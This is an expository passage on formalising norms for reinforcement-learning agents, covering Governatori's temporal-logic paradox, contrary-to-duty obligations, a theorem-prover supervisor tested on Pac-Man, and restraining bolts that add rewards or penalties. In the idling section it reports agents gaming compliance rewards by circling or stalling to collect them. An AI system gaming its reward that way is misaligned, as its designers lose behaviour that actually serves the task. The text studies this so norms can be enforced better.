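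The extension matters most when the agent does not know the machine and must infer it from the rewards it receives. With noisy rewards, earlier inference methods either find no machine that fits or build a huge one that fits the noise. The new algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are close enough to the observed ones. It requires a known limit on the size of the noise and assumes that the noise does not hide the difference between two distinct rewards. A courier with such an algorithm could in principle discover the rule about refusals by noticing that the same act is sometimes fined 50 and sometimes not fined, though the labelling function would still have to report refusals.

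Stochastic machines distinguish no more histories than ordinary ones, because they too have finitely many states and move between them deterministically. Corazza and colleagues also prove that two stochastic machines lead to the same optimal policy whenever their rewards have the same averages. A fine that is rarely imposed may therefore fail to enforce a prohibition. If the shopkeeper catches the courier only one time in ten, and the fine is still 50, the optimal policy is the same as with a certain fine of 5, and the courier steals because theft is still worth 15 on average.

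## The view that temporal logic cannot state an obligation

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that a temporal-logic formula can state a norm. The designer of the courier's reward machine assumes that it can when attaching numbers to a formula about refusals. Such a formula describes what happens in a run, while a norm prescribes what should happen and stays in force when someone breaks it. Once the courier has stolen the box, "the robot never takes an item after a refusal" is false, but "the robot must not take an item after a refusal" is still true and is the reason the theft was wrong.

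Governatori was thinking of programs that check whether business processes and software agents comply with the law. Many of these programs express both the behavior and the law in temporal logic. He thought this work would remain a "futile formal exercise" unless the formulas represent norms soundly. To show how they can fail to do so, he made up a short privacy act based on Australian law.

### The privacy act

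Let $A$ mean that an organization collects personal information, $B$ that it destroys this information before accessing it, $C$ that a court order authorizes the collection, and $D$ that the organization collects medical information, which the act treats as a separate category. The act has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order. ($A$ is forbidden, but $C$ makes it permissible.)
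2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defense. ($B$ compensates for the breach.)
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information. ($D$ is forbidden, but a permission for $A$ brings a permission for $D$ with it.)

Suppose an organization with no court order collects personal and medical information at once, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses its breach of Section 1. But the organization never had permission to collect personal information, so under Section 3 its collection of medical information was illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed without hesitation, though he calls this only a "pseudo empirical validation".

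To write the act in temporal logic, he needs stand-ins for "forbidden" and "permitted". A prohibition applies at every moment, so "$A$ is forbidden" becomes $\Box\neg A$. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, something is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory:

$$P\alpha \equiv \neg O \neg\alpha$$

"Always" and "eventually" are related in the same way, so "$A$ is permitted" becomes $\Diamond A$.

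The compensation in Section 2 causes trouble immediately. A natural attempt is $(\Box\neg A \wedge A) \to \Box B$, "if $A$ is forbidden and happens anyway, then $B$". Its first half can never be true, because $A$ cannot be absent from now on and also present now. A breach makes the formula for the norm false, so no other rule can refer to a norm that is in force and broken. Governatori gets around this with a new operator for compensation:

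$$\varphi \otimes \psi \;\equiv\; \Box\varphi \,\vee\, \Diamond(\neg\varphi \wedge \Diamond\psi)$$

Either $\varphi$ always holds, or it fails at some step and $\psi$ holds then or later. The whole act becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{N1:}\quad & \neg C \to (\neg A \otimes B) \\
\text{N2:}\quad & C \to \Diamond A \\
\text{N3:}\quad & \Box\neg A \to \Box\neg D \\
\text{N4:}\quad & \Diamond A \to \Diamond D
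\end{aligned}$$

The organization in the example produces the trace {A, D}, {B}, with no court order at any point. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3, the conditional that if $A$ never happens then $D$ never happens, is true because $A$ does happen. N4 is true because $A$ and $D$ both happen. All four formulas hold, so the encoding classifies the trace as compliant even though it contains an unexcused illegal act.

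### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in this particular translation, which treats "permitted" as "will happen". Under N2, an organization that obtains a court order and then decides to collect nothing has broken the law. N4 has the same flaw, since it requires anyone who collects personal information to collect medical information too. N3 should forbid $D$ whenever $A$ is forbidden, but it stops applying as soon as anyone does $A$, lawfully or not.

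They then sorted all possible runs into three groups, using only standard operators. In a fully compliant run, at every step either there is a court order or nobody collects anything:

$$\Box\big(C \vee (\neg C \wedge \neg A \wedge \neg D)\big)$$

In a weakly compliant run, someone collects personal information illegally at least once, but destruction follows every time, and nobody collects medical information without a court order:

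$$\Diamond(\neg C \wedge A) \;\wedge\; \Box\big((\neg C \wedge A) \to \Diamond B\big) \;\wedge\; \Box(\neg C \to \neg D)$$

All other runs are violations:

$$\Diamond\big(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\Diamond B))\big)$$

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. Governatori's trace satisfies the last, because its first step has $D$ without $C$, so this specification handles the case correctly. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a deadline for the destruction, and that "not read until destroyed" would translate Section 2 better than $B$ alone.

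Governatori had anticipated a reply like this. He conceded that his paradox refutes one formalization, not temporal logic itself, and that someone could collect all the lawful paths and derive formulas from them. He thought deriving formulas this way would be useless, because people would first have to work out for themselves which norms apply and which paths break them, and because checking a system against formulas derived from its own lawful paths would always succeed.

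The point about checking does not apply to the three formulas above. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the act, so a system nobody had in mind at the time can still fail them. The point about who does the reasoning is much stronger. Suppose the legislature decides that a person's consent, $E$, also makes it lawful to collect personal information. In a logic that can derive permissions, a lawyer adds the rule "if $E$, then $A$ is permitted", and the permission for medical information follows from Section 3. In the temporal-logic version, someone has to notice this consequence and replace all six occurrences of $C$ with $C \vee E$.

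Temporal logic can mark the compliant traces, at least for this act, but a person or another logic has to derive the obligations. The other logic has to be chosen with care, since Governatori notes that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, the best-known system. That system treats something as permissible if it happens in at least one acceptable situation, and a breach that someone has made good counts as acceptable. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes temporal deontic logics, which combine the two approaches and can state that an author ought to submit a paper before a deadline.

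In a later paper, *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no temporal-logic operator can stand for "p is obligatory when q" and also be true on exactly the paths that comply. Suppose there were such an operator, and take a path that complies with the obligation. The operator is true on that path. Its negation means that $p$ is *not* obligatory when $q$, which amounts to a permission, and no path can violate a permission. The path therefore complies with the negation too, so the negation is also true, a contradiction. This result is less damaging to temporal logic than it looks. The proof uses nothing specific to time and would work for any logic with ordinary negation. It shows that complying with a norm differs from making a sentence true. Neufeld and colleagues conclude only that $\Box(q \to p)$ describes the paths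 that comply with the obligation but does not state it.

Act-type prohibitions avoid much of this difficulty. The privacy act is hard to translate because it has exceptions and provisions for compensation. An exceptionless rule against theft has neither, and nobody who holds such a rule thinks that returning the box makes the theft acceptable. If $p$ marks a theft, $\Box\neg p$ picks out the right traces. Temporal logic has more trouble with the duties a thief still has after the theft.

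### Duties that follow a breach

Only someone who has stolen something has a duty to give it back. A duty of this kind is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because the agent has broken another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard such duties are to formalize. His puzzle consists of four sentences:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
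3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Write $g$ for "he goes" and $t$ for "he tells them". The direct translation into standard deontic logic is

$$Og, \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O\neg t, \qquad \neg g$$

The first two formulas imply $Ot$ and the last two imply $O\neg t$. He therefore ought to tell them and ought not to, which standard deontic logic rules out. Other translations remove the contradiction but make one of the sentences redundant. If sentence 2 becomes $g \to Ot$, it follows from $\neg g$ alone, since a conditional with a false first half is true. If sentence 3 becomes $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$, it follows from $Og$ alone.

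In Forrester's "gentle murder" puzzle from 1984, Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones. People want to conclude that he ought to do it gently, even though he ought not to do it at all.

Neufeld and colleagues show what happens when a designer puts such a pair of norms into one temporal formula. Let the primary norm be "when $q$, $p$ is obligatory" and the contrary-to-duty norm "when $q$ holds and $p$ fails, $r$ is obligatory". A formula that requires the agent to obey both reduces to the primary norm:

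$$\Box(q \to p) \,\wedge\, \Box\big((q \wedge \neg p) \to r\big) \;\equiv\; \Box(q \to p)$$

If the primary norm holds throughout, the condition $q \wedge \neg p$ is never true, so the contrary-to-duty norm adds nothing. The designer can instead require only weak compliance, which allows a breach if the agent then obeys the matching contrary-to-duty norm. Assuming that no other norm depends on the primary one and that the contrary-to-duty norm has no backup of its own, this leaves only $\Box((q \wedge \neg p) \to r)$, and the primary norm disappears. In the gentle murder example, the first formula means "never murder", which gives no guidance to someone who is going to murder anyway, while the second means "murder only gently", which permits gentle murder.

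They tested full and weak compliance in a small game. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, collecting wood and ore on the way, and bandits attack it in certain areas. The merchant should stay out of these dangerous areas, but if it is in one it should negotiate, which means handing over its goods. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. Under full compliance, the merchant cannot leave its home area. Under weak compliance, the best route goes through two dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them. A person would enter only the unavoidable area and hand over the goods there.

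Alechina and colleagues' specification does better because it has separate formulas for full and weak compliance, so it can rank keeping a norm above breaking it and then making amends. An algorithm that maximizes the probability of a single formula cannot use this ranking. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives each norm its own violation formula, with its own penalty.

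### A logic that derives obligations

Governatori and others have developed defeasible deontic logic, in which a program derives obligations from facts and rules, and further information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a *strict* rule always follows. The conclusion of a *defeasible* rule ($\Rightarrow$) follows unless something speaks against it. A *defeater* ($\leadsto$) cannot establish anything itself, but can block a defeasible rule. A designer can also rank rules that conflict. With a subscript $O$ for conclusions about what is obligatory, the courier's norms could be

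$$\begin{aligned}
r_1:\quad & \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{takes} \\
r_2:\quad & \textit{allowed} \leadsto_O \textit{takes} \\
r_3:\quad & \textit{takes},\; O(\neg\textit{takes}) \Rightarrow_O \textit{returns}
\end{aligned}$$

An obligation follows if some applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one. Rule $r_1$ makes it obligatory not to take the box when the shopkeeper has said nothing, but $r_2$ blocks that conclusion when the shopkeeper has said yes. The robot then has a *strong* permission, an explicit exception to a prohibition, whereas a *weak* permission is only the absence of a prohibition. If the robot takes the box without permission, the program derives that the taking was forbidden and that the robot must return the box. Rule $r_3$ can refer to a norm that is both in force and broken, which Governatori's first formula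 for compensation could not do.

Someone who believes that theft is never permissible can accept $r_2$, but only as part of the definition of "theft". Taking a box with the owner's consent is not theft, so the shopkeeper's consent changes the kind of act rather than making an exception to the norm. The logic treats a change in the kind of act the same way as an exception.

A theorem prover for this logic can also generate the temporal formula. Neufeld and colleagues' algorithm runs the prover on every possible set of labels and records the sets in which the agent fails an obligation. The resulting formula forbids the agent to enter states with those labels. With 20 propositions, this takes about a million runs of the prover, but the whole process is done only once, before training.

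Another version of the merchant game tests this on a permission that depends on another permission, which was the source of Governatori's paradox. The merchant must not harm the forest, but it may pick up wood if it has none, and if it may pick up wood, it may also cut down a tree. The algorithm's formulas led to the same route as using the deontic logic directly. So temporal logic can enforce a permission that was derived in another logic. However, the researchers picked the best routes under the formulas by hand, because the software they wanted to use was still under development.

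The game also exposed a problem with forbidding acts. The labels describe only states, so the algorithm has to translate "cuts down a tree" into "there is a tree here now and cut wood here at the next step". If wood is already lying in the next cell, a merchant that walks there from a cell with a tree also satisfies this description. The formula would then forbid the walk too, because it forbids a change of state that either act can produce. A separate proposition for each action, which Brafman and colleagues include in their logic, would avoid this problem.

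### The normative supervisor

A designer can also skip the formula and consult the prover while the agent acts. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, including Governatori, built such a system in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The supervisor starts work after the agent has finished training. At each step, it turns the current situation into facts, runs the prover on the facts and the norms, and removes every action the prover finds to be forbidden. The agent then chooses the action it values most from those that remain.

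If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor searches for the lesser evil. It assumes in turn that each action is obligatory and scores that action by the number of rules the prover applies minus the number defeated. This treats all norms as equally serious unless the designer changes the score.

The test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets while two ghosts wander about. A ghost normally kills Pac-Man on contact, but after eating a special "power pellet" Pac-Man can eat ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids this. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of norms, using an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts:

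| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid whole regions around power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

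The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten from 1.74 to about 0.04 per game, and Pac-Man won almost as often as before. Nearly all the remaining breaches happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with an edible ghost on either side. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this situation and one kind of dead end are the only ones in which Pac-Man has no lawful move. The supervisor looks only one step ahead, so it cannot keep Pac-Man out of such corridors unless somebody writes a norm against entering them.

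The last two rows show that the supervisor enforces a norm even when doing so makes the agent fail the whole task. In that respect it treats the norm as a real prohibition. Some of the losses, however, happened because the agent had learned its preferences without the norms. When the supervisor removed the agent's top-ranked move, the next best was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could then stand still until a ghost ate it.

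The same study tested permissions as exceptions. In one version, a Pac-Man that had eaten one ghost was allowed to eat any others. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Under the plain vegan norm, it ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The researchers think breaches became more common because eating the permitted ghosts earned it rewards, which taught it to get into situations where it could not avoid eating one. This could plausibly happen with any rule that lapses once broken, but the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be due to chance.

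The supervisor can also handle contrary-to-duty norms, but the evidence is limited. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still. They tested the rule in a single recorded situation with no lawful move, and the supervisor then recommended only stopping. In the merchant game, the supervisor got the merchant to obey both the primary norm and the contrary-to-duty norm as far as possible, which neither formula could do.

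In the vegan games, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most on an ordinary laptop, rarely with more than 50 rules. Looking for the lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. This is fast enough for playing Pac-Man, but running the prover during training as well could take hours. Neufeld and colleagues later used another method to train Pac-Man agents for up to 20 million steps, which took about five hours per agent. At 1.1 milliseconds a step, the prover alone would add about six hours.

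There is still a good reason to use the prover in training: the agent can learn to plan around the norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) has the supervisor decide which actions to punish. This approach could not at first handle contrary-to-duty norms, because it could not tell which of two unlawful actions was worse. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) fixes this by counting how many norms each action breaks. It also introduces a "normative filter", a function that replaces the calls to the prover at every step and makes training much faster. Neufeld's (2023) dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, covers both uses of the supervisor and calls them "effective, albeit flawed". It recommends combining them, so that the agent learns to avoid breaches and the supervisor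 blocks those it would still commit.

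## The view that norms are violations to be punished

The normative supervisor runs a theorem prover to judge the agent's actions. Another method needs less computation. It gives each norm a violation specification, a formula that is true exactly when the agent has broken the norm, and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the formula becomes true. On this view, temporal logic is needed only to detect violations, and the penalty serves the function that "ought" serves in a deontic logic. Neufeld and colleagues developed this method in 2024 by inverting an older one that rewards an agent for good conduct.

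### The restraining bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues named a learning problem after the restraining bolt, a device that a droid's owner in the *Star Wars* films can attach to limit what the droid does. In the learning problem, one party builds an agent with its own goal. A second party, an authority, wants the agent to follow certain rules and treats it as a black box.

The two parties describe the same world using different features. In one of the paper's examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its sensors report its position and the locations of items and people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell people apart or remember who has had what, so it learns to take the shortest path to anyone. The host wants it to serve exactly one drink and one snack to every person, and no alcohol to minors. To check this, the bolt needs data on each guest's identity, age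 and items received, perhaps from a face-recognition service.

Formally, the agent has an MDP with state set $S$, and the bolt is a pair

$$RB = \langle \mathcal{L}, \{(\varphi_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{m} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of possible combinations of the bolt's own features, and each $\varphi_i$ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over those features with a reward $r_i$. Nobody has to specify how $\mathcal{L}$ relates to $S$, because every action changes the world and the world determines both. At each step the bolt sends the agent the rewards of all formulas that are now true and the current state of each formula's automaton, but not the features themselves. The serving robot thus receives a signal that changes when a guest has had a drink, but no information about who the guest is.

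This division of labor would suit the courier. A city could write one rule about theft and fit it to robots from many manufacturers, if it knew roughly how large each robot's ordinary rewards were and could scale the rule's rewards to match. The robot would not need to understand speech, because the bolt's microphone would pick up the refusal and the automaton would move to "refused". The robot would then learn by trial and error how taking a box in that state affects its reward.

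### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem is that the restrained agent can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning on an MDP with states $Q_1 \times \cdots \times Q_m \times S$ and the reward

$$R'' = R_{ag}(s, a, s') + \sum_{i \,:\, q'_i \in F_i} r_i$$

where $R_{ag}$ is the agent's own reward. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem. The agent therefore needs only its own present state and the present automaton states. The proof goes as follows.

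1. Combine each agent state $s$ with the bolt's features $\ell$ at the same moment. The result is a decision process with non-Markovian rewards.
2. Add the automaton states $q$. By the equivalence theorem for extended MDPs, the reward is now Markovian, but the states are triples $(q, s, \ell)$ and the agent cannot observe $\ell$.
3. Show that the value of a triple does not depend on $\ell$, so that the agent can do without it.

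The third step has a gap. De Giacomo and colleagues replace $P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a)$ with $P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, a)$ because $q'$ follows from $q$ and $\ell'$ alone, but $s'$ and $\ell'$ may still depend on the earlier $\ell$. Suppose the first shop sometimes displays a sign that only the bolt's camera can read, and the shopkeeper always refuses when the sign is up. The automaton does not change state until the refusal, so the prospects of a robot that is about to ask depend on a sign it cannot read. The theorem holds when the hidden features affect the future only through the agent's own features and the automaton states.

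### Two experiments

In the arcade game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. De Giacomo and colleagues rewarded their agents for each brick hit. The bolt added a rule that the agents must clear the columns from left to right. Following this rule requires knowing which bricks remain, but the agents' own features covered only the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction.

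Two agents trained with the same bolt. One could only move the paddle sideways, while the other could also shoot bricks from below. The shooting agent learned to clear a 4-by-6 wall of bricks in order in five minutes of training, and the other learned to clear a 4-by-5 wall in order in an hour. This supports the claim that an authority can write a rule without knowing what the agent can do. Both agents learned the rule even though the game does not meet the condition that the proof needs, since whether the ball bounces or flies on depends on bricks that the agent cannot observe.

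In the party experiment, the robot had to make four deliveries to two people. After about a minute of simulated training, it had learned a policy that satisfied the host's rules. The people sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn from positions alone where not to bring alcohol. If guests changed seats, it could comply only by serving no alcohol to anyone, because the automaton would register that a minor had been given beer only after the robot had served it.

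The researchers chose training times long enough to find a compliant policy in every problem, so the experiments show little about how often agents would fail with less training. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee strict compliance during or after training. An authority may write any formula, including one the agent cannot satisfy.

### A reward for idling

The rules in these experiments were mostly tasks to complete, and a training run ended as soon as the agent satisfied the formula. Most norms are conditional and have no such end point. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account by two of the researchers, gives the example that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car also satisfies this rule whenever no pedestrians are there. If a bolt rewards the car whenever the rule is satisfied, the car can earn more reward by making the drive last longer.

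Neufeld and colleagues consider the norm "$\alpha$ is obligatory when $\beta$", whose compliance specification, $\Box(\beta \to \alpha)$, is true exactly when the agent has complied. If $\beta$ is never true on a trace, the automaton for this formula is in an accepting state at every step, so the original restraining bolt gives its reward at every step. In their experiments, agents went round in cycles to collect this reward.

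They work through an example from the merchant game, in a small world with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. The norm is "if at a tree, do not extract":

$$\Box(\textit{at\_tree} \to \neg\textit{extract})$$

The bolt gives a reward of $r$ per step for compliance. Starting in the dangerous area, the merchant has three policies to consider.

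- *Obey and trade* ($\pi_1$). It fights its way out, extracts ore and sells it.
- *Cut wood too* ($\pi_2$). It does the same but also extracts wood from the tree, which breaks the norm at one step.
- *Idle* ($\pi_3$). It stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying to escape, which never works in this game. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the maximum, and it loses 50.

With discount factor $\gamma$, the values are

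$$\begin{aligned}
V^{\pi_1} &= 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i \\
V^{\pi_2} &= 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - r\gamma^4 \\
V^{\pi_3} &= r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}
\end{aligned}$$

For the merchant to leave the tree alone, $V^{\pi_1}$ must exceed $V^{\pi_2}$. Most terms cancel, which leaves

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6$$

For it to go to market at all, $V^{\pi_1}$ must exceed $V^{\pi_3}$, so

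$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8 \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i}$$

With the typical discount factor of 0.9, $r$ must be above 103.14 to stop the woodcutting and below 59.99 to stop the idling. No number is both. Here are the three values for a few rewards:

| Policy | $r = 50$ | $r = 80$ | $r = 110$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and trade | 401.0 | 596.4 | 791.8 |
| Cut wood too | 435.9 | 611.6 | 787.3 |
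| Idle | 386.8 | 625.0 | 863.2 |

Up to about 73.6 the merchant does best by cutting wood, and beyond that by idling. Obeying and trading is never the best policy.

The formula for $V^{\pi_2}$ favors this conclusion by assuming that cutting the tree loses the merchant the reward for that step only. But once "always" has failed it stays false, so the original bolt, which never resets its automaton, would withhold $r$ on every later step too. With that correction, the reward needed to stop the woodcutting falls to about 22, and any $r$ between 22.1 and 59.9 gives the right behavior. The contradiction in this example therefore depends on the bolt resetting after each violation.

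The underlying problem remains, because there is a solution only because idling is limited. If the merchant could stay in the dangerous area forever without harm, $r$ would have to be below 21.6 to get it to go to market, and again no value would work.

A designer could also change the discount factor. At 0.8, the merchant cares less about distant rewards, and according to the published formulas any $r$ between about 76 and 123 works. Neufeld and colleagues answer that someone may already have tuned this factor to suit the agent's main task.

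De Giacomo and colleagues' original system offers another solution, since a formula can include a proposition *Done* that is true only at the end of a run. If the bolt gives its reward once, at the end, idling only delays the reward. In the merchant's world, a single reward of 195 would be enough. But a merchant that cuts down one tree loses the whole reward, and the bolt then gives it no reason to spare the rest.

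### Subtracting instead of adding

Neufeld and colleagues' solution is to reward nothing and punish breaches. In a normative restraining bolt, each pair consists of a violation specification $\psi_i$ and a negative reward $-r_i$, so at each step the agent receives

$$R(s, a) \;-\; \sum_{i \,:\, \psi_i \text{ is true}} r_i$$

In the small merchant world, with a penalty of 110 for cutting wood and no reward for compliance, obeying and trading is worth 75.4, trading and cutting wood is worth 70.9, and idling is worth −10.3. Any penalty above 103.14 makes obeying and trading the best of the three. The penalty has no upper limit, because an agent that does nothing no longer earns a reward for complying.

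An automaton can detect breaches from a stored table of transitions, without the theorem prover that Neufeld used in 2022. It can also track deadlines, which the prover-based method did not cover.

### Anderson's sanction

The inversion has a precedent in philosophy. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson proposed to reduce deontic logic to the ordinary logic of necessity and possibility. Smiley (2014), in *Relative necessity*, gives the definition: an act is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Writing $N$ for "necessarily" and $S$ for the sanction,

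$$F p \;\equiv\; N(p \to S), \qquad O p \;\equiv\; N(\neg p \to S)$$

An act is then permitted if one can do it without incurring the sanction. Lokhorst's *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (2006) states the general form of such systems with a positive constant $e$, "the good thing". $A$ is obligatory if $e$ implies $A$, so whoever fails to do $A$ loses the good thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* credits Ernst Mally with the first use of constants like these, though without the reduction.

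Governatori objects that a temporal formula for a norm becomes false when someone breaks the norm. Anderson's definition partly avoids this problem, because "necessarily, if the robot steals, the sanction follows" is still true after the courier has stolen a box. Similarly, the pair $(\psi, -r)$ stays in the bolt after a breach and applies to the next one.

An old objection is that many offenders escape punishment. If $S$ means an actual punishment, the definition implies that what they did was not forbidden. If $S$ means only that somebody has broken a norm, the definition is true but close to circular. The objection has less force in a simulator, where the designer can penalize every breach that the labels record. But Anderson left the sanction unspecified, while a learning agent needs a numerical penalty, and its behavior depends on the size of that penalty.

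### Violation specifications

When a compliance specification exists, a designer can negate it to get the violation specification. For a norm that applies at a single step,

$$\neg\Box(\beta \to \alpha) \;\equiv\; \Diamond\neg(\beta \to \alpha) \;\equiv\; \Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$$

The norm is broken if at some step $\beta$ is true and $\alpha$ is not. Neufeld and colleagues treat three types of obligation, two of them with a deadline $\delta$:

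| Obligation | What it requires once $\beta$ is true | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | $\alpha$ at the same step | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ |
| Maintenance | $\alpha$ at every step until $\delta$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta \;\mathcal{U}\; \neg\alpha))$ |
| Achievement | $\alpha$ at least once before $\delta$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha \;\mathcal{U}\; \delta))$ |

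The rule for vehicles at crossings is punctual. The courier's rule against taking a box while no permission has followed a refusal is a maintenance obligation, with permission as the deadline:

$$\Diamond(\textit{refused} \wedge (\neg\textit{allowed} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \textit{takes}))$$

A duty to return a stolen box before the shop closes is an achievement obligation:

$$\Diamond(\textit{stolen} \wedge (\neg\textit{returned} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \textit{closes}))$$

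This last formula becomes true only when the shop closes, so a robot that steals the box, delivers it at noon and then ends its run never breaks the duty to return it. The designer can fix this by also counting the end of the run as a deadline.

### After the first breach

Every violation specification begins with "eventually", so without some correction the agent would keep receiving penalties for one breach until the run ends. It would also have no further reason to obey, since another breach would add no penalty.

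Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the obligation is still in force. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, build this rule into the extended MDP. If the automaton for norm $i$ is in state $q_i$ and the present labels would move it to $\delta_i(q_i, \sigma)$, its next state is

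$$q'_i = \begin{cases} \delta_i(q_i, \sigma) & \text{if this is not a final state} \\ q_{i,0} & \text{if it is final and the norm is punctual or achievement} \\ q_i & \text{if it is final and the norm is maintenance} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the courier hears one refusal and then takes three boxes, one per step, with a penalty of 50 for each theft. The automaton returns to "refused" after each theft, so the penalties total 150. If it returned to its starting state after the first theft instead, it would have no record of the refusal, and taking the other two boxes would incur no penalty.

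### Exceptions as cancelling rewards

The normative bolt handles permissions only as exceptions to an obligation or prohibition, which Neufeld and colleagues note is also the only kind of permission in Mimamsa, a Sanskrit school of philosophy. Suppose that $\alpha$ is forbidden when $\beta_1$, but permitted when $\beta_2$ is true as well. The bolt then contains two pairs:

$$(\Diamond(\alpha \wedge \beta_1),\, -r), \qquad (\Diamond(\alpha \wedge \beta_1 \wedge \beta_2),\, +r)$$

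An unpermitted act costs $r$. A permitted act triggers both pairs, which cancel out.

They tested this with an "environmentally friendly" merchant. Extracting wood from a tree costs 100, but a merchant with no wood gets the 100 back:

$$(\Diamond(\textit{at\_tree} \wedge \textit{extract}),\, -100), \qquad (\Diamond(\textit{extract} \wedge \textit{at\_tree} \wedge \neg\textit{has\_wood}),\, +100)$$

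After training, the merchant extracted wood exactly once, so it made use of the permission and went no further.

Rewards can add up incorrectly when a norm has several exceptions. Suppose the merchant may also cut a tree if the owner consents, and the designer adds a third pair worth +100. A merchant with no wood and the owner's consent then receives −100 + 100 + 100, so it earns 100 for an act that is merely permitted. To prevent this, the designer must restrict the third formula to cases where the merchant already has wood. A logic that derives permissions would avoid this double counting.

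The designer must also think of every exception beforehand. Tulcan's thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), adds a value-based bolt that permits a breach whenever the values behind the norms justify it. This makes the agent more flexible in situations nobody foresaw, but it is the opposite of an act-type prohibition, which forbids a kind of action even when those values would justify it.

### Naming the act

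In the original bolt, the automata read only the labels of states. In the 2024 version they also read the agent's action, so a formula can contain *extract* or *unload* directly. Neufeld and colleagues made this change because norms often require or forbid an action regardless of the state it leads to. This is especially true of act-type prohibitions. The change also avoids the trouble their earlier algorithm had with tree-cutting.

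Naming the action does not always identify the kind of act. The courier's software could have a single command for "take" but not for "steal", so the formula still has to include the refusal and the absence of permission.

### The pacifist merchant

Without norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits. Neufeld and colleagues' "pacifist" bolt has one pair for each of the two norms from the earlier merchant game, the ban on dangerous areas and the duty to hand over the goods in an attack:

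$$(\Diamond\,\textit{at\_danger},\; -5), \qquad (\Diamond(\textit{at\_danger} \wedge \textit{attack} \wedge \neg\textit{unload}),\; -120)$$

For a single step in a dangerous area while bandits are attacking, the merchant loses 5 if it unloads and 125 if it fights. It loses nothing if it stays out of the area. These penalties rank the three options in the order the norms require. No single formula for full or weak compliance could do this.

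After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid. It then chose a safer route over one that had more resources but led through a second dangerous area. Without the resets, the merchant would have kept being penalized for its first entry whatever it did, and Neufeld and colleagues report that it would not have avoided the second area.

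The penalty for fighting is 24 times the penalty for entering because fighting lets the merchant keep goods it can sell at the market, and a small penalty would not make surrender worthwhile. The ratio does not measure how wrong the two acts are. The researchers found both penalties by trial and error, though their own algorithm later computed lower ones for the same norms. If the second dangerous area had richer resources, the penalty of 5 for entering might not keep the merchant out.

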